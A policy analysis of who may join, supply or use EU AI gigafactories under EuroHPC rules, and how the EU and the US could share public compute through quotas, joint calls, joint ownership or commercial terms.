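| Joining a consortium | Entities in Participating States, associated countries, OECD members and listed partner countries | Article 12b(3) and the tender | Eligible, but not as coordinator |
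| Supplying a consortium | Suppliers that meet the same country conditions | Article 12b(20) | Eligible |
| Buying time commercially | Non-EU users that meet the same country conditions and pass screening | Article 12b(17)(e) | Eligible |
| Using the EU's time | Users in the EU or a country associated with one of three EU programmes | Article 12b(15) | Not eligible |

The Council of the European Union's regulation opens consortia to Participating States and certain associated countries, and lets the call admit others that meet security requirements. It does not mention the OECD. EuroHPC used the option to admit other countries because the EU market might not offer everything a gigafactory needs. In the tender, EuroHPC stated that admitting these countries sets no precedent and that the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which gives foreign companies a right to bid for many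 public contracts, does not apply. An American company can therefore join only because EuroHPC chose to admit it, and EuroHPC could exclude it from a later call.

Every bidder must also notify EuroHPC of financial contributions of €4 million or more received from any one non-EU country in the previous three years. The duty also covers main suppliers known at the time of the bid, including any whose share exceeds 20% of the tender's value. An American chip maker could therefore have to disclose its income from US government bodies before a European consortium can win the contract.

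Consortia may buy hardware from any provider in Europe or "likeminded countries", according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. EuroHPC can also negotiate framework contracts for scarce components such as AI processors, and consortia can then order under those contracts.

Taiwan is not on EuroHPC's list of eligible countries, although its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. This shouldn't keep those chips out of Europe, because the country condition applies to the supplier the consortium selects, and Nvidia is an American supplier wherever its chips are made. But a Taiwanese server manufacturer might have to sell through a subsidiary in an eligible country.

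The Council wrote the country conditions for companies that will help run a gigafactory for years. Article 12b(17)(e) also applies them, through the hosting agreement, to a non-EU customer who wants to rent chips for a week. Kenya is not on EuroHPC's list, so a university in Nairobi apparently could not rent a gigafactory's chips even at full price, although it could rent identical ones from an ordinary data centre in Frankfurt.

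### The eligible countries and Pax Silica

Annex 7 of the tender lists 64 eligible countries and territories, 37 of them outside the EU. The list includes the UK, Switzerland, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the US, but not China. EuroHPC JU published it in July and reserved the right to update it before bids were due. It is still accepting bids for medium sites, so the list for those could change.

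Some countries qualify through a partnership with the EU. EuroHPC accepts Trade and Technology Councils, Digital Partnerships, Digital Dialogues, semiconductor partnerships and Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains for chips and AI. The European Commission signed its declaration for the EU in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026). Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the Philippines are on EuroHPC's list but belong to neither the OECD nor the EU's research programme, so they probably qualified through Pax Silica.

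The US qualifies as an OECD member, so it does not need Pax Silica. For other countries, the reference to Pax Silica gives the US government some influence over who may join or use a European facility. If EuroHPC added every new signatory to its list, American diplomats would in effect add potential customers for the gigafactories whenever they persuaded a country to sign. EuroHPC can prevent this by deciding on each country itself.

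### What a Cooperation Agreement would add

The Council of the European Union defined a Cooperation Agreement as an agreement between EuroHPC and a non-EU country on joining consortia and using gigafactories. Such an agreement applies to companies controlled from that country, so one with the US could cover both a Californian company and its Irish subsidiary.

None of the partnerships in the tender fits this definition well. EuroHPC is not a party to Pax Silica or to the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, and neither was set up to provide access to supercomputers. The regulation also accepts "a similar agreement with the Union", but Pax Silica is a declaration on supply chains and is not obviously similar. This matters little for American companies, but it could matter for an Emirati one, because a losing bidder might argue that a rival's partner from the United Arab Emirates was never eligible.

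A dedicated agreement would give American companies more security. The Council provided that restrictions on foreign participants should not "in principle" apply to those from countries with an agreement, and OECD members have no such protection. The agreement could also settle how operators treat American users. The tender leaves this largely to screening and, in sensitive cases, to approval by the Public Governance Body.

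But a Cooperation Agreement would probably not give Americans any of the EU's own computing time. Article 12b(15), which covers that time, lists only users in member states and associated countries. A court would normally follow this specific rule over the general mention of "user access" in the definition.

### Which countries share the EU's own time

For users based outside the EU, access to the EU's computing time depends on whether the country they are based in is associated with one of the three EU programmes. Citizenship does not affect eligibility, so an American researcher employed in Munich qualifies, but a German researcher employed in Boston does not.

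| Country | Join, supply or buy commercially | Association with EU programmes | The EU's own time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Yes | Horizon Europe, since 2024 | Eligible |
| Switzerland | Yes | Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, since 2025 | Eligible |
| Norway | Yes | Horizon Europe and Digital Europe | Eligible |
| Canada | Yes | One part of Horizon Europe, since 2024 | Probably eligible |
| South Korea | Yes | The same part, since 2025 | Probably eligible |
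| Japan | Yes | Negotiations on the same part ended in December 2025 | Eligible only once the association takes effect |
| US | Yes | None | Not eligible |

Canada and South Korea have joined only Pillar II of Horizon Europe, which funds joint research on global challenges and industrial technology. For consortium membership, the Council's regulation refers to "specified" associated countries, which lets EuroHPC choose among them. The paragraph on computing time omits that word, so partial association is probably enough for access. However, EuroHPC JU's launch announcement promised computing to users "resident in EuroHPC Participating States", which would exclude both countries. Only the regulation is binding, but EuroHPC's Governing Board should state in its access rules whether users in these countries are eligible.

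A more serious problem is that Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe Programme end in 2027, before any gigafactory is likely to open. For consortium membership, the Council included countries associated with "any subsequent relevant Union funding programme", but it did not repeat those words in the paragraph on the EU's computing time. Read strictly, that paragraph could leave British, Swiss and Norwegian users with no valid association when the machines start running in 2028.

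The omission looks like an oversight, and EU lawmakers could correct it when they create EuroHPC's successor. Each non-EU country would still have to join the new programmes. A British institute planning research for 2029 cannot yet count on free computing time at a gigafactory.

### How governments buy time in another country

Countries that host no gigafactory can still order public hours, but perhaps only if they committed money early. Before the call opened, EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* limited this option to states that had made a commitment through the joint procurement agreement. A government that did not join the agreement in 2026 may therefore have to buy hours as an ordinary customer, without the negotiated public price.

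The tender's wording covers all Participating States, so a EuroHPC member outside the EU, such as Norway, could apparently buy computing time if it had signed the agreement. It could not host a gigafactory, because every site must be in an EU country.

In its preliminary June slides, EuroHPC JU capped the combined purchases of all public buyers at €1 billion for a medium site and €2 billion for a large one. Phase 1 uses a fifth of each cap, which leaves €800 million and €1.6 billion. If the Phase 2 money arrives in full, the EU and the host country could use up the rest, so other governments would do better to order early.

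Timing also affects how long a purchase lasts. According to the slides, governments can sign specific contracts at any point in the framework contract's 78 months, and the service can continue for up to 24 months after the framework contract expires. Spending above the EU's contribution must comply with State aid rules, so a government can't use a large purchase to subsidise a favoured operator.

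National hours are also the easiest way for an American user to get publicly funded European computing time. Article 12b(15) restricts only the EU's hours, and public buyers would have the right to pass theirs on. Germany, for example, could give some of its time to a joint project with an American university, if German law allowed it and the American partner passed the gigafactory's screening.

### Foreign researchers on US public machines

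The US has no single rule for foreign users of its public compute. In the INCITE program, European teams compete for computing time on the same terms as US teams and pay nothing if they publish their results.

The NAIRR pilot was open only to applicants at American organisations. As in the EU, eligibility depended on location rather than citizenship, so a German citizen on the staff of an American university could apply. The permanent NAIRR programme may adopt different rules. Under the Genesis Mission, foreign institutions can join a project, but an American organisation has to lead it.

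The US is therefore more open than the EU with its largest scientific machines, but about equally closed with its AI research programme. The NAIRR restriction may matter more to AI researchers, because a European team that wants a few dozen GPUs for a month can't easily use INCITE instead.

### How the laboratories vet foreign users

A foreign scientist who wins computing time may still be refused an account. Under the Department of Energy's order on foreign national access, a laboratory has to approve each foreign citizen individually, even for remote access. The laboratory examines the person's citizenship and employer, the purpose of the work, and whether they would see export-controlled or other sensitive information. Citizens of countries that the department considers a particular risk, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, get closer scrutiny.

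Congress has set stricter rules for the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Since April 2025, a provision of the annual defence act has barred citizens of those four countries from the non-public areas of these sites unless the department grants a waiver. The provision does not cover Oak Ridge or Argonne, which house Frontier and Aurora respectively.

These checks can admit some members of a research team and exclude others. For example, a team at a German university might have six researchers, one of them an Iranian doctoral student. All six could use the EU's computing time at a gigafactory because they live in Germany. Oak Ridge would check each of them and might refuse only the student. The team's professor would then have to keep the student off the machine and possibly away from some of the data.

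The vetting protects computers that hold sensitive research, and a laboratory cannot judge a user's background from the name of their university. But vetting adds delay after a competition that already takes months. A team with members from several countries should ask the laboratory about access before applying, and plan work that can continue if one person's approval comes late.

### Export controls on chips and remote access

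The US Commerce Department requires licences to export advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. A shipment to a European-owned data centre in the EU normally needs no licence.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued its AI diffusion rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world. Only ten of the 27 EU countries, including Germany, France and Spain, were in the group of close allies with the fewest restrictions. Portugal and Poland were among those left out, so a gigafactory at Sines, in Portugal, would have faced limits that one in Germany would not. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

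American restrictions can also reach a gigafactory through its contract. EuroHPC JU's June slides included a planned duty to obey them, based on the EU–US trade statement of August 2025. In that statement, the EU said it planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The slides also barred contractors from moving processors elsewhere without the public buyers' agreement, so a consortium could break its contract by reselling spare chips even where US law allows the sale.

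Using a chip remotely is legally different from importing it. The US Commerce Department has long treated access to a distant computer as a service, so a researcher in Germany can log in to a machine in Tennessee without an export licence for its chips. In May 2025, however, the department warned that a cloud provider may need a licence if it knows a customer will train a model for a Chinese company to support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Controls on software and technical data also still apply to downloads from the machine.

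The Remote Access Security Act, the main legislative proposal of 2026, would narrow this gap by letting the Commerce Department control foreign users' remote access to sensitive items much as it controls exports of those items. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January, but it also needs the Senate's approval to become law. Even then, the bill would not require anyone to get a licence until the department wrote the rules.

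Such rules could affect gigafactories as well as American data centres, because US-made chips generally remain subject to US export law after they leave the country. The department could, for example, restrict a foreign company's use of Nvidia chips in Germany. Consortia that sign long contracts with foreign customers should follow the bill's progress and include a clause covering changes in US law.

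Supporters of the bill can argue that it makes little sense to forbid selling a chip to a company that can rent the same chip online. This is a strong argument for controls on Chinese military users, but a much weaker one for licences that would also cover British or German scientists, who can buy the chips outright. If the Commerce Department writes such rules, it should exempt countries to which it already allows exports without a licence.

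### Three applicants in both systems

The table applies these rules to a team at a German state university, a start-up with 20 employees in Boston and a British government institute that studies AI safety. The NAIRR row uses the pilot's rules.

| Route | German university team | US start-up | British safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU's gigafactory time | Admitted, free | Refused, unless it has an eligible base | Admitted, free, while the UK is associated |
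| A European government's gigafactory time | That government decides | That government decides | That government decides |
| Commercial gigafactory time | Admitted, pays | Admitted after screening, pays | Admitted after screening, pays |
| INCITE | Can compete: free if it publishes | Can compete: free if it publishes, full cost if it keeps results private | Can compete: free if it publishes |
| NAIRR | Refused | Admitted if it has a federal grant | Refused |
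| Genesis Mission | Only in a US-led team | Can lead a team | Only in a US-led team |

**The German team** has the widest choice. As a public body in a member state, it can use the EU's computing hours for free under Article 12b(15), although it still has to win an allocation. In the US, it is ineligible for NAIRR because of its location, but it is eligible for INCITE, where the laboratory vets team members to decide who gets an account.

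**The start-up** could join a gigafactory consortium, supply it with software or rent its chips, because the US is on EuroHPC's list. It cannot apply from Boston for the EU's own computing time, because the US is not associated with any of the three programmes. It could, however, open a subsidiary in Dublin, which would be established in the EU. With 20 employees across the group, the subsidiary would probably still count as a small company, so its computing time for innovation work would be free.

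Closing this apparent loophole completely would be a mistake, because a subsidiary that employs engineers and develops products in Ireland is the kind of company the EU wants to attract. To exclude subsidiaries that are only a postal address, the Governing Board could ask for evidence of real work in an eligible country. That would be easier to check than who ultimately controls every small company that applies.

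**The British institute** qualifies for the EU's computing time through the UK's association with Horizon Europe, and gets it free because it is a government body. Any special rules the Governing Board writes for security-related projects might affect the institute, because it tests models for dangerous capabilities.

In the US, the same institute can apply to INCITE with a very large project. For smaller experiments, its most practical options are to rent American chips commercially or to work with a US university that can apply to NAIRR. The university would have to lead the project and ask NAIRR whether its British colleagues could have accounts.

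## How an EU–US access arrangement could be built

The simplest way for the EU and the US to share public compute would be to choose research projects together and let each side provide time on its own machines. They could also swap computing time directly, but Europeans can already compete for free time on the largest US machines, so the EU would gain less from a swap than the US would. A jointly owned facility would cost tens of billions of euros, and buying time commercially helps only users who can pay. Nobody appears to have published a plan for exchanging gigafactory time with the US, so its terms have to be inferred from other arrangements.

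### How existing partnerships divide time, costs and control

The closest precedent is HANAMI, a project in which European and Japanese scientists use each other's supercomputers. It has a budget of €5 million and runs from March 2024 to February 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *HANAMI*. Science|Business' *EU and Japan agree to share supercomputers in groundbreaking deal* (2023) reports that 14 European and 10 Japanese organisations planned to take part, working on climate, medical and materials models. Their main task is to move existing programs to unfamiliar machines and test them. EuroHPC's machines rely on accelerators, which Japan's Fugaku lacks.

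The call for proposals, CORDIS's *EU-Japan Partnership*, asked applicants to arrange reciprocal access to Fugaku and EuroHPC's LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5 under each machine's own access policy. This left the owners in control, but RIKEN, which runs Fugaku, had agreements with only some of the European institutions, so project members from the others could not use the machine. In June 2025, more than a year after the project began, RIKEN R-CCS (2025) announced a letter of intent with EuroHPC to widen access.

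| Arrangement | Who gets time | Who pays | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANAMI (EU and Japan) | Project members, under each machine's rules | An EU grant supports the project, and each side runs its own machines | Each machine's owner |
| INCITE (US) | The best proposals from any country | The US government | The Department of Energy |
| CERN (particle physics, Geneva) | Experiments that its scientific committees choose | Member states, roughly in proportion to national income | A council in which each member state has one vote |
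| ITER (nuclear fusion, France) | All members share the results | The EU pays about 45% of construction and six other members about 9% each, mostly in equipment | A council of the seven members |
| Japanese investment at Portsmouth | No computing time announced for Japan | Japan funds the gas plants | The US government leases land to SB Energy, which develops the data centre |

CERN does not give scientists more time on its facilities if their country pays more. This works in particle physics because every member can use the published results and no company is waiting to sell them. Governments would find the same rule harder to accept for compute used to build AI models with commercial value.

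ITER's members mostly supply parts instead of cash. This keeps manufacturing jobs in their own countries but has made the machine hard to assemble, and the project is many years late. The US left in 1998 and returned in 2003. A European partner in a shared computing facility would also risk losing American funding partway through.

Investment alone may not bring access, so a government that wants computing time has to put it in the contract. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy and Power America’s AI* (2026) lists $33.3 billion in Japanese funding for gas generation at Portsmouth, out of $550 billion that Japan has promised to invest across the US, but mentions no computing time for Japan. Japan gets a financial return under the two governments' investment memorandum of September 2025. They split the cash flow equally until Japan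 has recovered an agreed amount, and then the US keeps 90%.

### Swapping computing time

Under reciprocal quotas, each side would set aside a fixed number of computing hours for the other's researchers. The best argument for this is that the two sides own different machines. Frontier's GPUs are slower than an H100 at AI work but faster at the 64-bit arithmetic that many scientific simulations need. A European group that models the climate and an American group that trains language models could both gain by swapping machines. Neither side would have to pay the other, and users would learn whether their software depends on one supplier's chips.

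The idea has supporters, though not for an EU–US exchange in particular. HANAMI's coordinator, France Boillod-Cerneux, hoped in 2023 that the project would become permanent. The EU-Japan Centre's *HANAMI Highlights EU–Japan HPC Cooperation* (2025) reports that a HANAMI policy paper has since recommended joint funding and shared access to supercomputers. *Federated Compute for Europe (EuroAI)*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, suggests starting with two or three centres. Each would offer a small part of its capacity under preset rules and keep full control over what runs.

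A worked example shows how much time a quota might involve. At €2 an hour, the public purchase at one large gigafactory in Phase 1 equals about 4,570 H100-equivalents. If 5% of that went to American researchers, the annual quota would be:

- 4,570 × 5% = about 228 H100-equivalents
- 228 × 8,760 hours = about 2 million H100-equivalent hours a year
- 2 million × €2 = €4 million a year, or €20 million over the five-year contract.

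Two million hours would cover 40 Fast Lane awards of the maximum size, or 29% of a training run that reaches the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The same percentage of the public time at all seven sites would be about 10 million hours a year.

The EU could not supply these hours from its own half of the purchase, because the gigafactory regulation reserves that half for users in the EU and associated countries. Unless lawmakers changed the rule, the host country would have to provide the whole quota, using 10% of its hours. EuroHPC could not simply repay the host country with EU time, because the Council of the European Union tied each funder's hours to what it pays. Several governments would probably have to split the quota.

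### Who on the US side has time to exchange

The Department of Energy is the most realistic partner because it owns large machines and can allocate some of their computing time. A Frontier node does about as much AI work as 1.6 H100s, so the 2 million hours from the gigafactory would match 1.25 million node-hours on Frontier. That is within the range that INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* gives for a single award in 2027.

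| Source of US time | Approximate annual size on Frontier | Share needed for 1.25 million node-hours | Suitability for an exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | 37 million node-hours | 3% | Poor: a reserved quota would weaken open competition |
| ALCC | 20 million | 6% | Good: the department's managers already choose projects that serve its priorities |
| Director's discretion | 6 million | 20% | Suitable for tests, but too small for the whole quota |

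The figure for director's discretion assumes that INCITE's 37 million node-hours are 60% of the total. NAIRR would be a more natural partner for AI research, but companies and other agencies contribute its computing and would have to agree to foreign users. Solstice has much newer chips than Frontier, but the department has not published its share of the hours. The federal-land data centres have no known public computing time to exchange.

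The main weakness of a swap is that Europe would be giving up computing time for access it largely has. The Department of Energy already lets European teams compete in INCITE, whereas Americans get none of the EU's gigafactory time. American negotiators could reasonably ask for something in return for keeping INCITE open. A formal quota would mainly protect Europe against losing access, since a future US administration could close INCITE to foreign teams much more easily than it could ignore an agreement.

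### Matching unlike machines

EuroHPC has already set conversion rates between different chips so that it can compare bids. In the tender, it scores an H100 at 1, a B300 at 3.02, and a chip in Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system at 7.26. A quota of 228 H100-equivalents would therefore be about 76 B300s or 31 Vera Rubin chips.

The score combines a chip's arithmetic speed with how fast it can fetch data from memory. For each number format, such as 16-bit or 8-bit, the calculation is:

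P = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ (I × BW ÷ f) + 1 ÷ C)

C is the number of operations per second, BW is the memory bandwidth, I is a fixed number of operations per byte fetched, and f is the constant 0.001. A chip gets a low result if either its arithmetic or its memory is slow. EuroHPC then takes a weighted average of the results over seven formats and divides it by the H100's result.

The weights favour newer AI chips. Four-bit formats make up 22.5% of the score, although the H100 has no hardware for them, and 64-bit arithmetic does not count. A team that trains in 16-bit formats would gain less from a Vera Rubin chip than its score of 7.26 suggests. Under Epoch AI's ratio of about 2.5 for the B300, the same quota would equal 91 chips instead of 76. The formula also leaves out the network between chips, which matters a lot for large training runs. The two sides could deal with this by publishing one rate for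 AI and another for simulations, and fixing both before anyone applies.

Equal hours on different supercomputers do not guarantee equal results. *Europe and Japan push supercomputing boundaries* (Cassauwers, 2026) describes how HANAMI's researchers check that a program's results stay consistent across machines. Visitors would need some hours to move and test their software, and it would be sensible to count those separately from the quota.

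The gigafactory purchase also includes development platforms and ready-made AI services, whereas a leadership computer mainly gives experts access to hardware. The exchange should cover only managed hardware, though either side could add other services for free.

Priority is harder to match than speed. A team that needs 1,000 chips for ten days would get the same number of hours from 250 chips for 40 days, but its model may not fit on the smaller block, and the results would arrive a month late. Gigafactory operators promise only their best efforts to provide a large block. An exchange could count an hour only if the host provides it by an agreed date and in the block size reviewers approved. Undelivered hours would carry over to the next year, and any hours visitors don't use would expire.

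The agreement should state the quota in H100-equivalents, not Frontier node-hours. Frontier will be about six years old when the first gigafactories open, and Oak Ridge is already preparing a newer machine, Discovery.

### Choosing research projects together

In a joint call, EuroHPC and a US agency would invite proposals from transatlantic teams and review them together. Each side would then fund its own researchers and give them time on its own machines. This design fits current law best. A team's European members could work at a gigafactory and its American members at a national laboratory, and they could share the results. For example, they could repeat the same training experiment on both machines to check whether a safety test gives the same result.

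EuroHPC has experience with such calls. After HANAMI, it planned a second call with Japan, on quantum computing, which, according to CORDIS, would again require reciprocal access. Kengo Nakajima of RIKEN told Cassauwers that the next stage of cooperation should focus more on AI for science. An EU–US call on AI would be a small extension of this cooperation, although neither source proposes one.

Joint calls tend to be small and temporary. If HANAMI's €5 million were split equally among its 14 European organisations over three years, each would get about €120,000 a year, enough for one or two researchers. The project ends in February 2027. CORDIS's *Hpc AlliaNce for Applications and supercoMputing Innovation* lists among the project's reports a survey of the machines' access policies and recommendations for lasting cross-access. EuroHPC could use both as a starting point for talks with the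 US.

An American member of a joint team still could not log in to a gigafactory to use the EU's share of computing time. This is inconvenient, but it matters less in a joint project than in a swap because the American's European colleagues can run the jobs.

### Owning a facility together

Most published proposals for large-scale compute sharing call for a "CERN for AI", a research centre that several governments would fund and run together. The strongest argument for it is that a single site could have more computing power and talent than any member government could afford alone. Even JUPITER's €273 million contract was large enough that EuroHPC paid half, and a frontier AI facility costs many times more.

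The most detailed plans are European. *Building CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a research centre set up as an EU Joint Undertaking, the same legal form as EuroHPC. It estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, about the same as for all seven gigafactories. The EU, member countries and companies would provide most of the money, and the centre would earn some by licensing technology and renting out compute. An earlier report by the think tank proposed one hub for researchers and one to five for computing, with partnerships open to like-minded countries outside the EU.

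The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* suggests about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips. Each has two GPUs, so by EuroHPC's scores they would equal roughly 1.4 million H100s, more than twice the combined minimum for all the gigafactories.

Other supporters care more about the institution than the number of chips. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), the AI professor Holger Hoos and his colleague Morten Irgens call for one independent centre with long-term public funding. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that CERN succeeds partly because a treaty secures its money for decades and its people and equipment are in one place. Seven gigafactories under separate companies have neither advantage.

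None of these plans is designed for joint EU–US ownership. If the two sides split €30–35 billion equally, each would pay €15–17.5 billion, which is more than the maximum public funding for the whole gigafactory programme. They would also have to agree on a location, and one of them would be funding a machine subject to the other's laws.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, supports a CERN for AI but considers the lack of a detailed plan its biggest obstacle. He thinks such a plan has to fit the interests of both companies and countries. That will be difficult in the US, where the leading companies already have more compute than a joint centre would. They would have little reason to share their methods with it.

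*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that realistic versions of such a centre would do little for safety. A version that merged all the leading companies and paused their work might do more, but governments are unlikely to agree to it. The essay argues instead for a treaty that bans the most dangerous activities, followed by an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy. This objection is serious if the centre is meant to make AI safer, but weaker if it is meant to give researchers computing time, which a treaty would not provide.

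### Buying time under agreed rules

Europeans can already rent computing time in the US, and Americans who pass screening will be able to rent time on the gigafactories once they open. Under the commercial design, the EU and the US would agree on standard terms for these purchases, covering screening, data protection and changes in export rules. A US agency could then buy computing time for its researchers without negotiating every contract from scratch.

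This avoids the problem of exchange rates, because each buyer compares price and quality for itself. It is also the quickest design to start and the easiest to stop. Nobody appears to have proposed it as an EU–US agreement, but it fits how both governments already work. EuroHPC treats foreign users as paying customers, and the EU said in the August 2025 trade statement that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

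Long contracts would need a way to adjust prices. For Phase 2 purchases, EuroHPC JU will adjust 80% of the original price using one index for inflation and another for the rental price of advanced chips, and leave the other 20% fixed. If chip rental prices halved while the inflation index rose by 10%, the new price would be 0.8 × 1.1 × 0.5 + 0.2, or 64% of the original. The buyer would get most of the benefit of the fall, and the fixed 20% would give the operator some protection. An American agency could ask for the same formula.

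The weakness is that a university group with no computing budget gets nothing from better contract terms unless someone else pays. Congress would have to give an agency such as NSF money to spend on such groups' behalf, and members might ask why American taxpayers should fund a European data centre when the US has plenty of its own.

### The case for keeping public compute at home

Some argue that neither side should share at all. KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI association, urged EuroHPC to put European users first at facilities that the EU and its member countries help finance, and to exclude consortia dominated by non-European cloud companies. The public will get only about a tenth of Phase 1 capacity, so any hours given to American users would be unavailable to European start-ups and universities.

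Americans can make the same argument about their own machines. INCITE turned away about 50 good proposals for 2026, and 1.25 million node-hours would be enough for nearly two median awards on Frontier. Foreign users also require security checks and pose some risk of espionage. A government that relies on a partner's machines could let its own capacity fall behind and then lose access in a trade dispute.

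A fair swap returns as many hours as it gives away, which answers part of this argument, but it also has running costs. If administration and security checks cost €1 million a year, they would use up a quarter of the value of the 5% quota in the example. To justify that expense, the exchanged hours would have to be considerably more useful to the visitors than to the researchers at home, which will be true only for projects that need the other side's hardware.

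The case against sharing is therefore persuasive for a general quota in Phase 1, when public compute time is scarcest, but much weaker for joint calls, in which each side's researchers keep using that side's machines. KI Bundesverband's concern about dominant cloud companies does not apply to a few university teams, since they would have no control over the facility.

### What the agreement would have to specify

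The rules in this table are inferences from the precedents and the laws on each side. They would apply to a swap, and most would also suit a joint call.

| Clause | Possible rule | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible users | Staff and students of any university, public body or non-profit research institute in the EU or the US | Separate agreements with each institution left some HANAMI members without access |
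| Joint review | One panel with equal numbers from each side makes one decision | Two separate reviews would double the wait and could disagree |
| Data and models | The team owns its data and results, and the host gains no rights to them | A host could otherwise claim a valuable model |
| Export licences | The host identifies any licence a project needs before the award starts | A late licence could use up the team's time |
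| Security checks | The host decides on each person within 30 days | Teams cannot plan around an open-ended check |
| Audit | Both sides publish the hours promised, delivered and used each year | Neither side can otherwise tell whether the exchange is fair |
| Suspension | The host can stop a dangerous job at once but must give written reasons within five working days | Users need protection against mistakes and political pressure |
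| Disputes | A joint committee decides how many hours one side owes the other | Neither government wants to appear in the other's courts |

Existing rules would limit some of these clauses. The panel can choose a project, but it cannot make a US laboratory admit a particular foreign citizen. If a laboratory refuses a team member, the agreement should let the team replace that person, have a colleague run the jobs, or postpone its award without losing computing hours.

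At a gigafactory, some American users might also need the Public Governance Body's approval. The body would save time by approving the whole exchange once, with conditions, and then reviewing only unusual projects. The operator would still screen each user.

Ownership terms need to be more detailed for models than for ordinary research data. Copyright may not protect a model's weights, so the team members should settle by contract who can use, sell or publish them. The contract should also name the organisation responsible for the model under the EU's AI Act. If the computing hours are free, the governments could require the team to publish its results, as INCITE does, except for weights that would be dangerous to release.

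The audit clause is necessary because the gigafactory regulation requires annual data only on the EU's computing time, so the data may not include hours that a national government gives to American researchers. Auditors would need records of who used how many chips and when, but they would not need to see the research.

### EU courts and US agencies

Disputes under a gigafactory's hosting agreement go to the EU's courts, whose jurisdiction a US agency could not easily accept. Contract claims against the federal government normally go to the US Court of Federal Claims, and an agency generally needs authority from Congress to submit to a foreign court. The Antideficiency Act also forbids agencies from promising money that Congress has not provided, so a US agency could not agree to pay open-ended compensation.

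The two systems can be reconciled if the US agency does not sign the hosting agreement. EuroHPC and the consortium would still take their disputes to the EU's courts, while a separate agreement between the governments would entitle American researchers to their computing hours. If an operator failed to deliver those hours, the European side would owe the US replacement hours and pursue the operator under EU law. On American machines, the laboratory's user agreement would apply under US law, and the US government would owe the Europeans any missing hours.

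The EU and the US have solved a similar problem before. American universities had objected to signing the EU's research grant agreements, partly because of their terms on governing law and audits. In October 2016, the European Commission and the US government signed an arrangement that let American organisations work with EU-funded teams without signing those agreements. Each side continued to fund its own researchers under its own rules.

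The Court of Justice does not allow an outside tribunal to give binding interpretations of EU law, which limits what a joint committee could decide. The committee should be able to count missing hours, but it probably could not rule on whether a gigafactory had screened its users correctly under Article 12b.

Replacing missing hours with other hours also suits the American side better than paying damages. The agency's lawyers would still have to confirm that it can promise computing time several years ahead, since Congress funds the machines annually. To limit this risk, the agreement could cap what either side owes at one year's quota and let either leave with a year's notice, once any running projects have finished.
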